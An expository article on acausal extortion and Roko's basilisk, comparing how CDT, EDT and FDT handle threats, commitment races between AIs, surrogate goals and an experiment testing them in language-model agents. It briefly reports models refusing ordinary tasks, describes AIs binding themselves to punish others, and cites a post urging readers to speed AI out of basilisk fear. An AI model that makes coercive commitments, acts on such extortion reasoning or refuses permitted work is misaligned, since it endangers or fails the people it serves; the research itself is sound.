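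These figures also depend on the influencer leaving alone the people it expects to refuse. If it instead punishes every refuser, whatever it predicted, the target loses 10 by giving in and 100 by refusing. Her policy can't change those losses, so she gives in under all three theories. FDT gives her a reason to refuse only when refusing makes a threat less likely.

A target may not know which kind of influencer she faces. Let u be the probability that it punishes every refuser, and suppose that otherwise it is selective and 95% accurate. Her expected loss is 9.5 + 0.5u from a policy of giving in and 5 + 95u from a policy of refusing. Refusing is better only if u is below about 4.8%, so she has to be more than 95% sure that the influencer is selective. This gives influencers a reason to commit to punishing every refuser, though targets can make commitments too.

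### Threats that nobody sends

In most acausal cases, the target receives no letter. She works out that an influencer may exist, and must choose without learning whether it has picked her out. Suppose the influencer will later read the records and punish her only if it predicted that she would give in and she refused. If she gives in, she loses 10 for certain, since she must help without knowing whether she needs to. If she refuses, she still loses 100(1 − a) on average, so refusing is better when a is above 0.9.

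FDT and EDT targets both refuse above this threshold. The EDT target has received no letter, so refusing is good evidence that the influencer never singled her out. But she gives in to the same influencer if its threat reaches her before she decides, so it has a reason to announce itself to her if it can.

A CDT target knows that her choice can't affect whether the influencer has already singled her out, so she helps if she thinks the probability that it has is above 10%. That probability depends on what she expects herself to do, and her expectation can be self-fulfilling. If the influencer is 95% accurate and she is sure she will give in, she thinks it has probably singled her out, so she gives in. If she is sure she will refuse, she puts the probability at only 5%, so she refuses. If she starts out thinking there is more than about a 6% chance that she will give in, she will conclude that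 she should, so a CDT target who doubts that she will refuse is much easier to extort than one who is confident of it.

An influencer that can never observe the target can't be selective in this way. If it targeted only people it expected to give in, it would assume they had all complied and never punish anyone. It has to punish the people it predicts will refuse. If its predictions are correct with probability a, a helper loses 10, plus another 100 with probability 1 − a, while a refuser loses 100 with probability a. Helping is the better policy when a is above 0.55, so EDT and FDT targets both help. A CDT target refuses because nothing she does can affect the influencer. Refusing won't protect her from an influencer that punishes people regardless, but an influencer that wants help gains nothing by targeting her.

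### Rewards

Suppose a siren pays 20 to everyone it predicts will comply, and its predictions are correct with probability a. Complying costs 10, and the target must choose before she finds out whether the siren has paid her. The expected value of complying is 20a − 10. The expected value of refusing is 20(1 − a), since the siren sometimes pays a refuser by mistake. Complying is better when a is above 0.75.

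A siren's offer has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with smaller payoffs. If the reward is R and complying costs c, EDT and FDT targets comply when the siren's accuracy is above 1/2 + c/(2R). This threshold is 50.05% in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the reward is $1,000,000 and the cost is $1,000. A CDT target never complies, whatever the siren's accuracy. If the siren is 95% accurate, the reward is 20 and the cost is 10, a CDT target averages 1, while EDT and FDT targets average 9.

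If the target can see the reward before she decides, only people who receive it have to do anything in return. Complying is then worth 10a, and the threshold falls to two thirds. But an EDT target who already has the reward keeps it and does nothing, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when both are transparent.

The next table compares the selective basilisk, whose targets learn of the threat before they choose, with the siren whose targets choose before they learn of the reward.

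| Accuracy | Give in to the basilisk | Refuse the basilisk | Comply with the siren | Refuse the siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −7 | −30 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | −8 | −20 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | −9.5 | −5 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Better prediction makes it more worthwhile to comply with the siren and less worthwhile to give in to the basilisk. The theories respond as follows, with the accuracy at which each answer applies:

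| What the target faces | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selective basilisk whose threat has reached her | Gives in | Gives in | Refuses above 0.91 |
| A selective basilisk that sends no message | Above 0.9, does what she expects to do | Refuses above 0.9 | Refuses above 0.9 |
| A basilisk that punishes every refuser it observes | Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |
| A basilisk out of reach that punishes predicted refusers | Refuses | Gives in above 0.55 | Gives in above 0.55 |
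| A siren whose reward she can't yet see | Refuses | Complies above 0.75 | Complies above 0.75 |
| A siren whose reward she already has | Refuses | Refuses | Complies above 0.67 |

### "Accept all good trades, ignore all blackmail"

In his July 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "an obvious equilibrium" in which people engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He added that a formal proof would require a better version of TDT. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own policy.

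When the influencer is 95% accurate, FDT gives the same answers as this rule for both the basilisk and the siren. At 80%, an FDT target still accepts the siren's bargain but breaks the rule by giving in to the basilisk, which loses her 8 on average instead of 20. At 70%, she gives in to the basilisk and turns the siren down. Ignoring blackmail is therefore good advice against influencers that predict well and don't bother with people they expect to refuse, but FDT does not recommend it in every case.

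Yudkowsky is right that the rule can be an equilibrium. But as with Alice and Bob, there is another equilibrium, in which influencers punish every refuser and every target gives in. Establishing the rule would require showing that rational agents would reach the first equilibrium and not the second. Yudkowsky and Soares don't attempt this in their later paper, which fixes the blackmailer's policy from the start.

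The rule also requires the target to know which proposals are blackmail. A commenter on Wolfgang Schwarz's essay *On Functional Decision Theory* suggested an awkward case. In Schwarz's reconstruction, a woman pays a man the $20 she owes him for walking her dog, then later asks for $9 back. She can't harm him if he refuses, but she convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9.

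An FDT dog walker returns $9 of his $20 pay to the client, because he ends up with $11 if FDT prescribes returning the money and $10 if it doesn't. A CDT dog walker who already had the $20 would keep it all. If the client habitually cheats people of half their pay, her proposal is an offer that leaves the FDT dog walker a dollar better off. If she would cheat him only to get the $9, it is blackmail, and he would do better to be someone who refuses. Her proposal is the same in both cases, so he can't apply a rule of refusing blackmail without knowing why she underpays people.

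### XOR blackmail

EDT and FDT also differ in a case where no one can carry out a threat. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) call this case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do if she received a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

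- she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites and will not pay on receiving the letter.

Once she receives the letter, she can be sure that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. An EDT agent therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because sending the predictor money won't remove any termites. An FDT agent refuses because she thinks her decision affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. The predictor has modelled her, whereas the infestation doesn't depend on her decision function.

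Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. People who would refuse to pay receive the letter only when they have termites, and they lose $10,000 on average. People who would pay receive it only when they don't have termites, which is 99% of the time, so they lose an average of $990 to the predictor on top of the same $10,000 average loss to termites. Willingness to pay changes when people receive the letter but not how often they have termites.

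Levinstein and Soares think the case shows that EDT is fatally flawed. It is a harder case for EDT than the smoking and baseball examples, where a defender can say that the agent has already learned all the bad news from her own inclinations. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence fails here, because an EDT agent who knows herself perfectly still pays. But she would refuse if she chose her policy before any letter arrived, since she would then expect paying to lose her $990 on average, with no benefit. An evidential theorist who chooses policies this way can avoid the objection, but must sometimes ignore what she has just learned.

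Despite its name, XOR blackmail involves no threat in the sense of a plan to leave the target below her baseline. The predictor doesn't control whether her house has termites. In effect, she pays for the good news that it doesn't. An ordinary EDT agent can therefore lose money to someone with no power to hurt or reward her, as long as that person can predict her and choose when to send the letter. If the predictor did put termites in the house of everyone it expected to refuse, it would be a real basilisk, and an FDT agent would pay too.

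### Schwarz's objection

In 2018 the philosopher Schwarz published his objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a journal. In his main example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and she is certain that she will never be in this position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT tells her not to, because if she were the kind of person who refuses, she probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. He replies that she has already been blackmailed, so avoiding it is not one of her options.

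The commenter James objected in 2022 that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the formula for selective influencers gives a reliability threshold of 1,000,000/1,000,001, so FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. Schwarz answered that his example works as long as FDT recommends refusing at some level of reliability. He is right, but people who follow FDT will very rarely be in the position he describes.

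Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. If 1,000 CDT targets and 1,000 FDT targets face the selective basilisk at 95% accuracy, it threatens 950 of the CDT targets, who lose 10 each, or 9,500 in all. It threatens 50 of the FDT targets, who lose 100 each, or 5,000 in all. The FDT group loses less overall, but among threatened targets, those who follow CDT lose far less.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare how agents do on average, including agents who never face the decision problem in question. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) often do better on that measure, but he thinks it fairer to compare how agents do in a given decision problem, however they came to face it. He admits that he can't prove this from premises the other side would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome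 depends on what agents do and not on which theory they follow. Schwarz doubts that anyone can define this kind of fairness without assuming that FDT is right.

Another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, is that the person reading the letter may not be a real victim. The blackmailer has to predict what the target would do if she received the letter, so the reader could be the hypothetical target in that prediction, and refusing makes this much more likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Dxu's argument might have some force if the blackmailer ran a simulation that the target couldn't tell from her own life, but it has little if the blackmailer relies on a good knowledge of people.

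### Pride instead of a new theory

Schwarz offers another way to avoid extortion. Someone who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer will refuse even if she follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. MacIntosh's solution for influencers was similar, since he wanted them to care about keeping their word.

In the running example, the target would have to hate giving in enough to count it as an extra loss of more than 90. This would protect her from selective influencers, but it would also make her refuse an influencer that punishes everyone who refuses. An FDT target would pay that influencer 10 to avoid losing 100. Pride also wouldn't help her accept a good offer from a siren that had already made its prediction. Schwarz accepts that his proud CDT agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks this hardly matters because such problems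 practically never arise in worlds like ours. That is a reasonable answer for ordinary blackmail.

He also argues that FDT can make its followers miserable. In his example, a man knows that having children would ruin his life, but has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all, so he has children. A CDT agent in his place would not have children and would live happily.

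One commenter replied that the comparison is unfair because the FDT agent's existence depends on what FDT recommends and the CDT agent's does not. James thought the father could not have faced the same choice, since the father's own existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz pointed out that the son needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice. The example is hard to assess without an exact version of FDT, but it shows how an FDT agent might give up a great deal to secure something she already has.

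### The bomb

The recent essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes the same objection using a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if it expected her to take the right one. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying it expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what she does.

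Under FDT, she should take the left box and burn. The case has the structure of a selective basilisk, in which the demand is $100 and the bomb punishes only people the predictor expects to pay. Refusing to pay is the best policy unless she would give up more than about 10²⁶ dollars to avoid burning to death. The essay argues in response that she can see the bomb, so she knows that taking the left box will gain her nothing.

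A defender of FDT replied in the comments on LessWrong that this reasoning assumes CDT and would also lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would if she could see the million, but someone can take one box when she doesn't know what is in it and still refuse a box she knows contains a bomb. EDT allows this combination. The bomb case is a strong objection to FDT for anyone who thinks a choice should depend on the situation the chooser knows she is in.

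*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that FDT and CDT aren't really rivals, because FDT is about which commitments to make. But this leaves open whether someone who never made a commitment should now act as if she had.

### Supposing something impossible

The calculations so far assume that the influencer's prediction would be different if the target decided differently. Under FDT, this means supposing something impossible, that a fixed mathematical calculation has a different result. The theory still lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

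Schwarz worries that anything follows from an impossible assumption. If so, a target who supposes that FDT recommends refusing could equally well conclude that the blackmailer would leave her alone or that the blackmailer would write to her every day.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that the problem is narrower than this and can be solved, although he favours CDT. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function I actually use, or whichever function I happen to use. On the second reading, a target who supposes that her algorithm's output is "refuse" may be imagining that she is a different sort of person, which is possible. Most people don't know what algorithm they follow, so the second reading suits them, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code may need the first reading. In that case, Kocurek proposes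 that the agent reinterpret the terms it uses to state the impossible assumption, which keeps its probabilities consistent. He leaves open which method of reasoning about such assumptions is best.

Even on the easier reading, the target has to know how her decision is connected to the prediction. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that if the predictor uses an algorithm merely similar to hers, there is no fact about what it would predict if her algorithm gave a different output. A LessWrong commenter replied that the foundations of causal reasoning are also unclear. But people can test a causal claim by changing one thing and watching another, and as Kocurek notes, there is no comparable method for determining what would follow from an impossible assumption.

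FDT's recommendation also depends on how a predictor makes its forecasts, not just on how accurate they are. Levinstein and Soares imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. An FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the forecast does not depend on her decision. Similarly, a blackmailer might notice that people with brown eyes nearly always pay, and write only to them. An FDT target with brown eyes should then pay, however accurate the blackmailer has been, because refusing would not have prevented the letter.

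## Commitment races and ways to make threats harmless

A target with a firm policy of refusing threats is fairly safe from influencers that leave likely refusers alone. But an influencer can also commit to a policy of punishing every refuser, hoping that targets will adapt to it.

Parfit described both moves in 1984. He called someone who always carries out threats a threat-fulfiller, and someone who always ignores them a threat-ignorer. In his example, two people share a desert island and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, because his master would gain nothing by killing them both. But Parfit notes that this works only because the master "foolishly" never threatened to disregard such a change, which would have made becoming a threat-ignorer suicidal.

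### Binding first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers what happens when both sides anticipate this and choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. When two of them meet, the one that commits first controls the other. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins.

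Alice and Bob can play the same game with the payoffs from Roko's argument, in which paying costs her 10 and being punished costs her 100:

| Who binds first | What follows | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, to punishing any refusal | Alice pays | −10 | +10 |
| Alice, to never paying | Bob leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both, each unaware of the other | Alice refuses and Bob punishes her | −100 | −1 |

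Kokotajlo stresses that an agent can commit "first" without acting earlier in time. Bob might not exist for another thousand years and still be first, if Alice works out what he is committed to before she settles her own policy. If she finds that he punishes everyone who refuses his demands, her best reply is to comply, which gives him a reason to be that sort of agent. She can avoid this by committing before she thinks about him, and he has the same reason to commit before he thinks about her. They would do better jointly if they learned about each other before committing, but each gains by committing while still ignorant of the other.

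Updateless agents are in the same position. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which can be no wiser than the agent is at that moment. He once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and who was fortunately unable to commit herself to it.

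Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. The first counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The second judges demands by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing $10, but the first has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, each gets two thirds of its maximum, which is $3.33 for the first and $6.67 for the second. Both rules are reasonable, but if each AI commits to its own before they meet, neither can back down.

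Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they are wise enough to do so. He also expects AIs to be more prone to this than people, who rarely fight to the death over a principle. An AI could bind itself by changing its code, and others might find its commitments easier to believe. He is not certain that the problem is serious, but thinks it could matter a great deal if acausal trade is real.

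### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose he and another player have $10 to divide, and he thinks $5 each is fair. The other player demands $6, and both get nothing if Yudkowsky refuses. He accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so asking for $5 would have been better. Committing to the demand earlier would not help the other player, because Yudkowsky's response depends on the size of the demand and not on when it was made.

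The same rule works for any demand above $5:

| Demand | Highest probability of agreeing | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average loss to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

When the demand is $6, this policy gets the responder $3.33 on average, while always agreeing would get him $4. He accepts the loss so that nobody who can predict him has a reason to demand more than $5.

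The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement. In the dispute between the two bargaining solutions, the AI that favours Nash would accept a demand for $6.67 about three quarters of the time, instead of going to war over it. The other AI would still get about $5 on average.

But an agent can use the rule only once it knows what is fair. A player who sincerely believes that $6 is his fair share can apply the same rule to someone who demands $5, and agree only four times in five, since he thinks the other side deserves $4. One commenter pointed out that this player could also punish people according to how far their idea of fairness is from his, to give them a reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky said that he would not reward anyone who tried this. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky would lose money by refusing, and that nothing guarantees that most superintelligences would share his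 view of which pressures to resist.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he could not resolve and said he had only meant to describe properties that a solution should have.

His rule also gives much less protection against a basilisk than against a greedy bargainer. A responder who refuses an unfair split loses only his share of the money, but a basilisk can do far more harm. Bob gains 10 if Alice pays and loses 1 if he has to punish her, so she must pay with a probability below 1/11 to make his threat unprofitable. If he has already bound himself to punish refusals, she then loses about 92 on average, which is hardly better than the 100 she would lose by always refusing. The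 rule discourages Bob from making the threat if he thinks about her policy first, but does little for her otherwise.

Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but was not confident that people would build such AIs. He also saw some grounds for optimism. Bullying is worthwhile only if most others are likely to give in, since fights with stubborn agents waste resources. An AI could also find a good way to bargain before thinking about what hostile agents might commit to.

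### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (Knight Lee, 2025) builds on this last idea. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Lee thinks each side can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't look at the other side first, because a distant agent can't influence anyone who has not yet simulated it.

Two sides that can't see each other's commitments may still make demands that add up to more than is available, so Lee proposes graded punishments. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small overlap wastes 6% of the pie. If both demand 60% under the same rule, each is left with 20%, and if both demand two thirds, nothing is left.

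Lee's confidence fell within days. On 13 April he put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to reach it. On 16 April he reported a potentially fatal flaw. People in these discussions often imagine a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple and stubborn that punishing it is pointless. Suppose Alice makes an exception to her commitment and yields to any agent that became such a rock before it knew she would make the exception. This seems harmless, since her exception can't have encouraged those agents to become rocks. But if many agents reason as she does, becoming a rock without thinking about anyone else is a winning strategy, and the race starts again. Lee still thinks that graded punishments could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

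Another answer is to ask where the rock came from. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that an agent should swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but not one that used to be a driver and became a boulder because it expected others to swerve. Someone replying to Lee adds that if most rocks with ultimatums began as greedy bargainers, people will learn to suspect them all. This approach could work against rocks in general, but a real boulder does the same damage whatever its origin, and the target has to judge an influencer by its history, which may be the hardest thing to find out about a stranger.

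### Surrogate goals

Even if nobody can prevent every threat, a target may be able to arrange for failed threats to do no real harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld, then a researcher there, suggested a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

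In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She gives herself a new goal of preventing the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She now maximises U + V, where U is her old utility function and V represents her aversion to the sphere. She gives V enough weight to make the sphere seem as bad as death. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. She may still pay, as she might have before. But if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes a useless platinum sphere and she stays alive.

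The goal has to concern something very rare, so that it doesn't distract her from what she really wants. It also has to be separate from her original goals. If she chose "prevent murder", Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Baumann suggests that she count bigger spheres as worse, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes will plan a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

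The hardest requirement is that the change should make threatening her neither more nor less attractive. Suppose Alice gives in to 60% of threats, and that Bob gains 10 when she pays and loses 1 when he carries out a threat:

| What Bob threatens | Bob's cost if she refuses | Bob's average gain | Alice's average loss by her original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| To punish her | 1 | 5.6 | 46 |
| To make the sphere | 1 | 5.6 | 6 |
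| To make an expensive sphere | 2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| To make a cheap sphere | 0.5 | 5.8 | 6 |

If making the sphere costs Bob more than punishing her, he will go on threatening to punish her. If it costs less, he will threaten to make the sphere instead, but extortion will be slightly more profitable, so she can expect more of it. If the costs are equal, he has no reason to prefer either threat, and a slight advantage for the sphere is enough to make him choose it. Baumann also warns against surrogate goals that leave threateners worse off, because threateners would then have a reason to punish people for adopting such goals, and would do so by harming what those people originally cared about.

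In practice Alice may not know how much Bob would lose by carrying out a threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a case where only the threatener knows how much he would lose by carrying out each threat, for example because of how third parties would react. If these losses vary between threateners, a sphere that the average one would rather threaten will leave some who still prefer to threaten her life. She can get them to switch by making the sphere more attractive to threaten, but this weakens her bargaining position against everyone else.

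Bob must also believe that she cares about the sphere. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before. Once she really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to keep this secret from him, so Baumann advises announcing the change before making it. With AIs, the threatener might be able to check the target's goals by running an accurate simulation of it, or the builders could include the surrogate goal from the start.

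Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it because the new goal is unstable. Once Alice truly dreads platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect herself from threats about them, by adding another surrogate or by deleting the first. Baumann answers that she could also come to care about keeping her new values. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its values, because it would take threats about spheres seriously if that were the best policy by its original values.

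### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language-model agents respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its online directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

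They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of suitable responses to threats. The third divided the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as the equivalent ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten version. The last conversation contained no sign that the original threat was harmless, so this could not affect the model's response. The fourth method used the same steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

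The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to check that the models had not started to put too much weight on saving banknotes.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
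|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method and fine-tuning also had little or no effect on general tests of ability. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, because a model that detects no surrogate threat behaves as usual. With GPT-3.5, however, the method produced valid responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

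These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models would do. The scenarios were also simple. Each had one threat with an obvious harmless equivalent, and the agent could only give in or refuse. If the agent could also run advertisements to counter the rumours, it is unclear what the matching response to a threat to burn money would be. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, so the researchers first had to write instructions that produced more sensible behaviour.

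The experiments also had no threatener, so they show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless one. Since the agent cares equally about both, a threatener has no reason to switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, at the risk of changing how it treats threateners who don't know about the surrogate.

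### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes another, simulated conflict. The parties make the same demands as before, but if bargaining fails, they abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

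Suppose two AIs each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before either can see the other's demand. A real war would destroy 80% of the resource and give each side an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 10%. If they instead simulate the war and abide by the result, nothing is destroyed and each can expect 50%. They don't have to agree on what division is fair, which was a problem for Yudkowsky's rule.

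Agents may have reasons to refuse this scheme, even though it seems very attractive. Each side may worry that the other will demand more once a failed negotiation no longer does much harm, just as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni discusses a condition meant to rule this out, which requires an agent to demand exactly what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Agents who stay out of the scheme might also bargain harder against those who join. And if the parties prefer different schemes, they will have to bargain over which one to use.

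In 2024 DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton gave conditions under which agents would each choose to join the same scheme, and none would end up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. Their proof assumes that the agents commit independently and don't expect those who stay out to punish those who join. It also makes the more demanding assumption that each can check how the other would have behaved if it had committed to something else. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They find efficient ways to tell, in some cases, whether a safe improvement exists, and prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

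DiGiovanni thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If the agent sets its demands first, it can be greedy, because it knows that its successor will face only harmless threats. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about those threats, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent that wants to use a surrogate goal may therefore have its own reason to hurry.

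### Bargaining that ignores the power to hurt

Another approach is to choose a bargaining rule that doesn't give anyone a larger share for being dangerous. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that several standard rules, including the Nash solution, can be derived from contests in which each side tries to maximise its own gains minus the other side's. One of these rules, the CoCo value, splits the best possible total equally, then adjusts the shares by half of either side's advantage in that contest.

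Suppose Alice and Bob have $10 to divide and neither has an advantage, so each gets $5. Now suppose Bob has a button that would cost Alice $4 and himself $1. Pressing it would put him $3 ahead in the contest, so the rule gives him $6.50 and her $3.50. He gains $1.50 by owning the button, even though he never has to press it.

Adding buttons of this kind doesn't change the ROSE value, the post's alternative, but it still has trouble with conditional threats. One reader pointed out that a game can have several ROSE values, so the players might threaten each other over which to use. Another described a baker who has already made a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. By this reader's calculation, the rule sets the price at one cent, so the baker would need to negotiate before baking.

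### Without any messages

An agent can follow Yudkowsky's rule without communicating, since it is only a policy. But the rule deters an influencer that can't make contact only if the influencer predicts how often the target will agree. An influencer that predicts only whether she usually agrees can't distinguish a target who agrees five times in six from one who always agrees. The target must also guess what the influencer wants and how much of it would be fair, because nobody has made her an offer.

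Refusing to look is easier when the other side is far away, since a stranger in another part of the universe can't force anyone to simulate it. But Lee's rock shows that refusing may not be enough. An agent that thinks about stubborn strangers only in general terms can still decide to yield to them, and a stranger who guesses this has a reason to be stubborn.

Surrogate goals depend more heavily on what the influencer knows. An influencer that simulates Alice in detail will discover that she dreads platinum spheres, but one that only reasons about what people like her tend to want would never think of a sphere 42.82 cm across, and would threaten something she really values. Baumann suggests that agents who can't communicate would need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to settle on it separately. Nobody has proposed a convincing one, and an arbitrary object is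 a poor candidate. The surrogate goal must also cover spheres that Alice will never see, since an influencer out of reach can make them only in its own region.

Simulated wars and the ROSE value work only if both sides adopt the same scheme, and if they can't communicate, each has to arrive at it independently. Agents that can read each other's code might be able to do this. An influencer that can only guess at Alice's policy can't tell whether she would have demanded less if it had refused to take part, so it has little reason to trust her enough to accept a harmless substitute for war.

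## Whether such influence can reach human beings

A person may change her plans because of a basilisk that will never exist. In 2025 a LessWrong user asked for one clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion. The following April the same user wrote *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), which goes through the answers and finds none of them decisive. It concludes that someone who has already thought about the basilisk in depth would do best to help bring advanced AI about sooner. If a reader took this advice, the post would have influenced her, and it would have done so even if no AI was ever going to punish anyone. (Most readers disliked the post, and voted it down to −8 points.)

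An agent influences a person acausally only if what she expects of it depends on what it would really do. A child who stays out of the woods because of a story about wolves would stay out even if there were no wolves, but a shepherd who stays out because he has found fresh tracks would not. Someone thinking about a future AI has no such evidence, so she has to make her expectations match the AI's conduct by reasoning alone. A commenter in an older LessWrong thread, *Is acausal extortion possible?*, thought that nobody can reason this accurately yet, and called any case of a person giving in to such extortion "merely a testament to the power of human imagination".

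### What a person would need to know

In his 2014 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reprints the comment in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) and still considers it a fairly good explanation.

The argument builds on the bluffing objection. Alice would have to tell, at least slightly better than by chance, whether a future AI would really punish her. She learned this about Bob from his code. For an AI that nobody has built, she has only general considerations, such as that it would be clever and would probably prefer to exist. These apply equally to an AI that would punish her and to one that would bluff, so she reaches the same conclusion about both.

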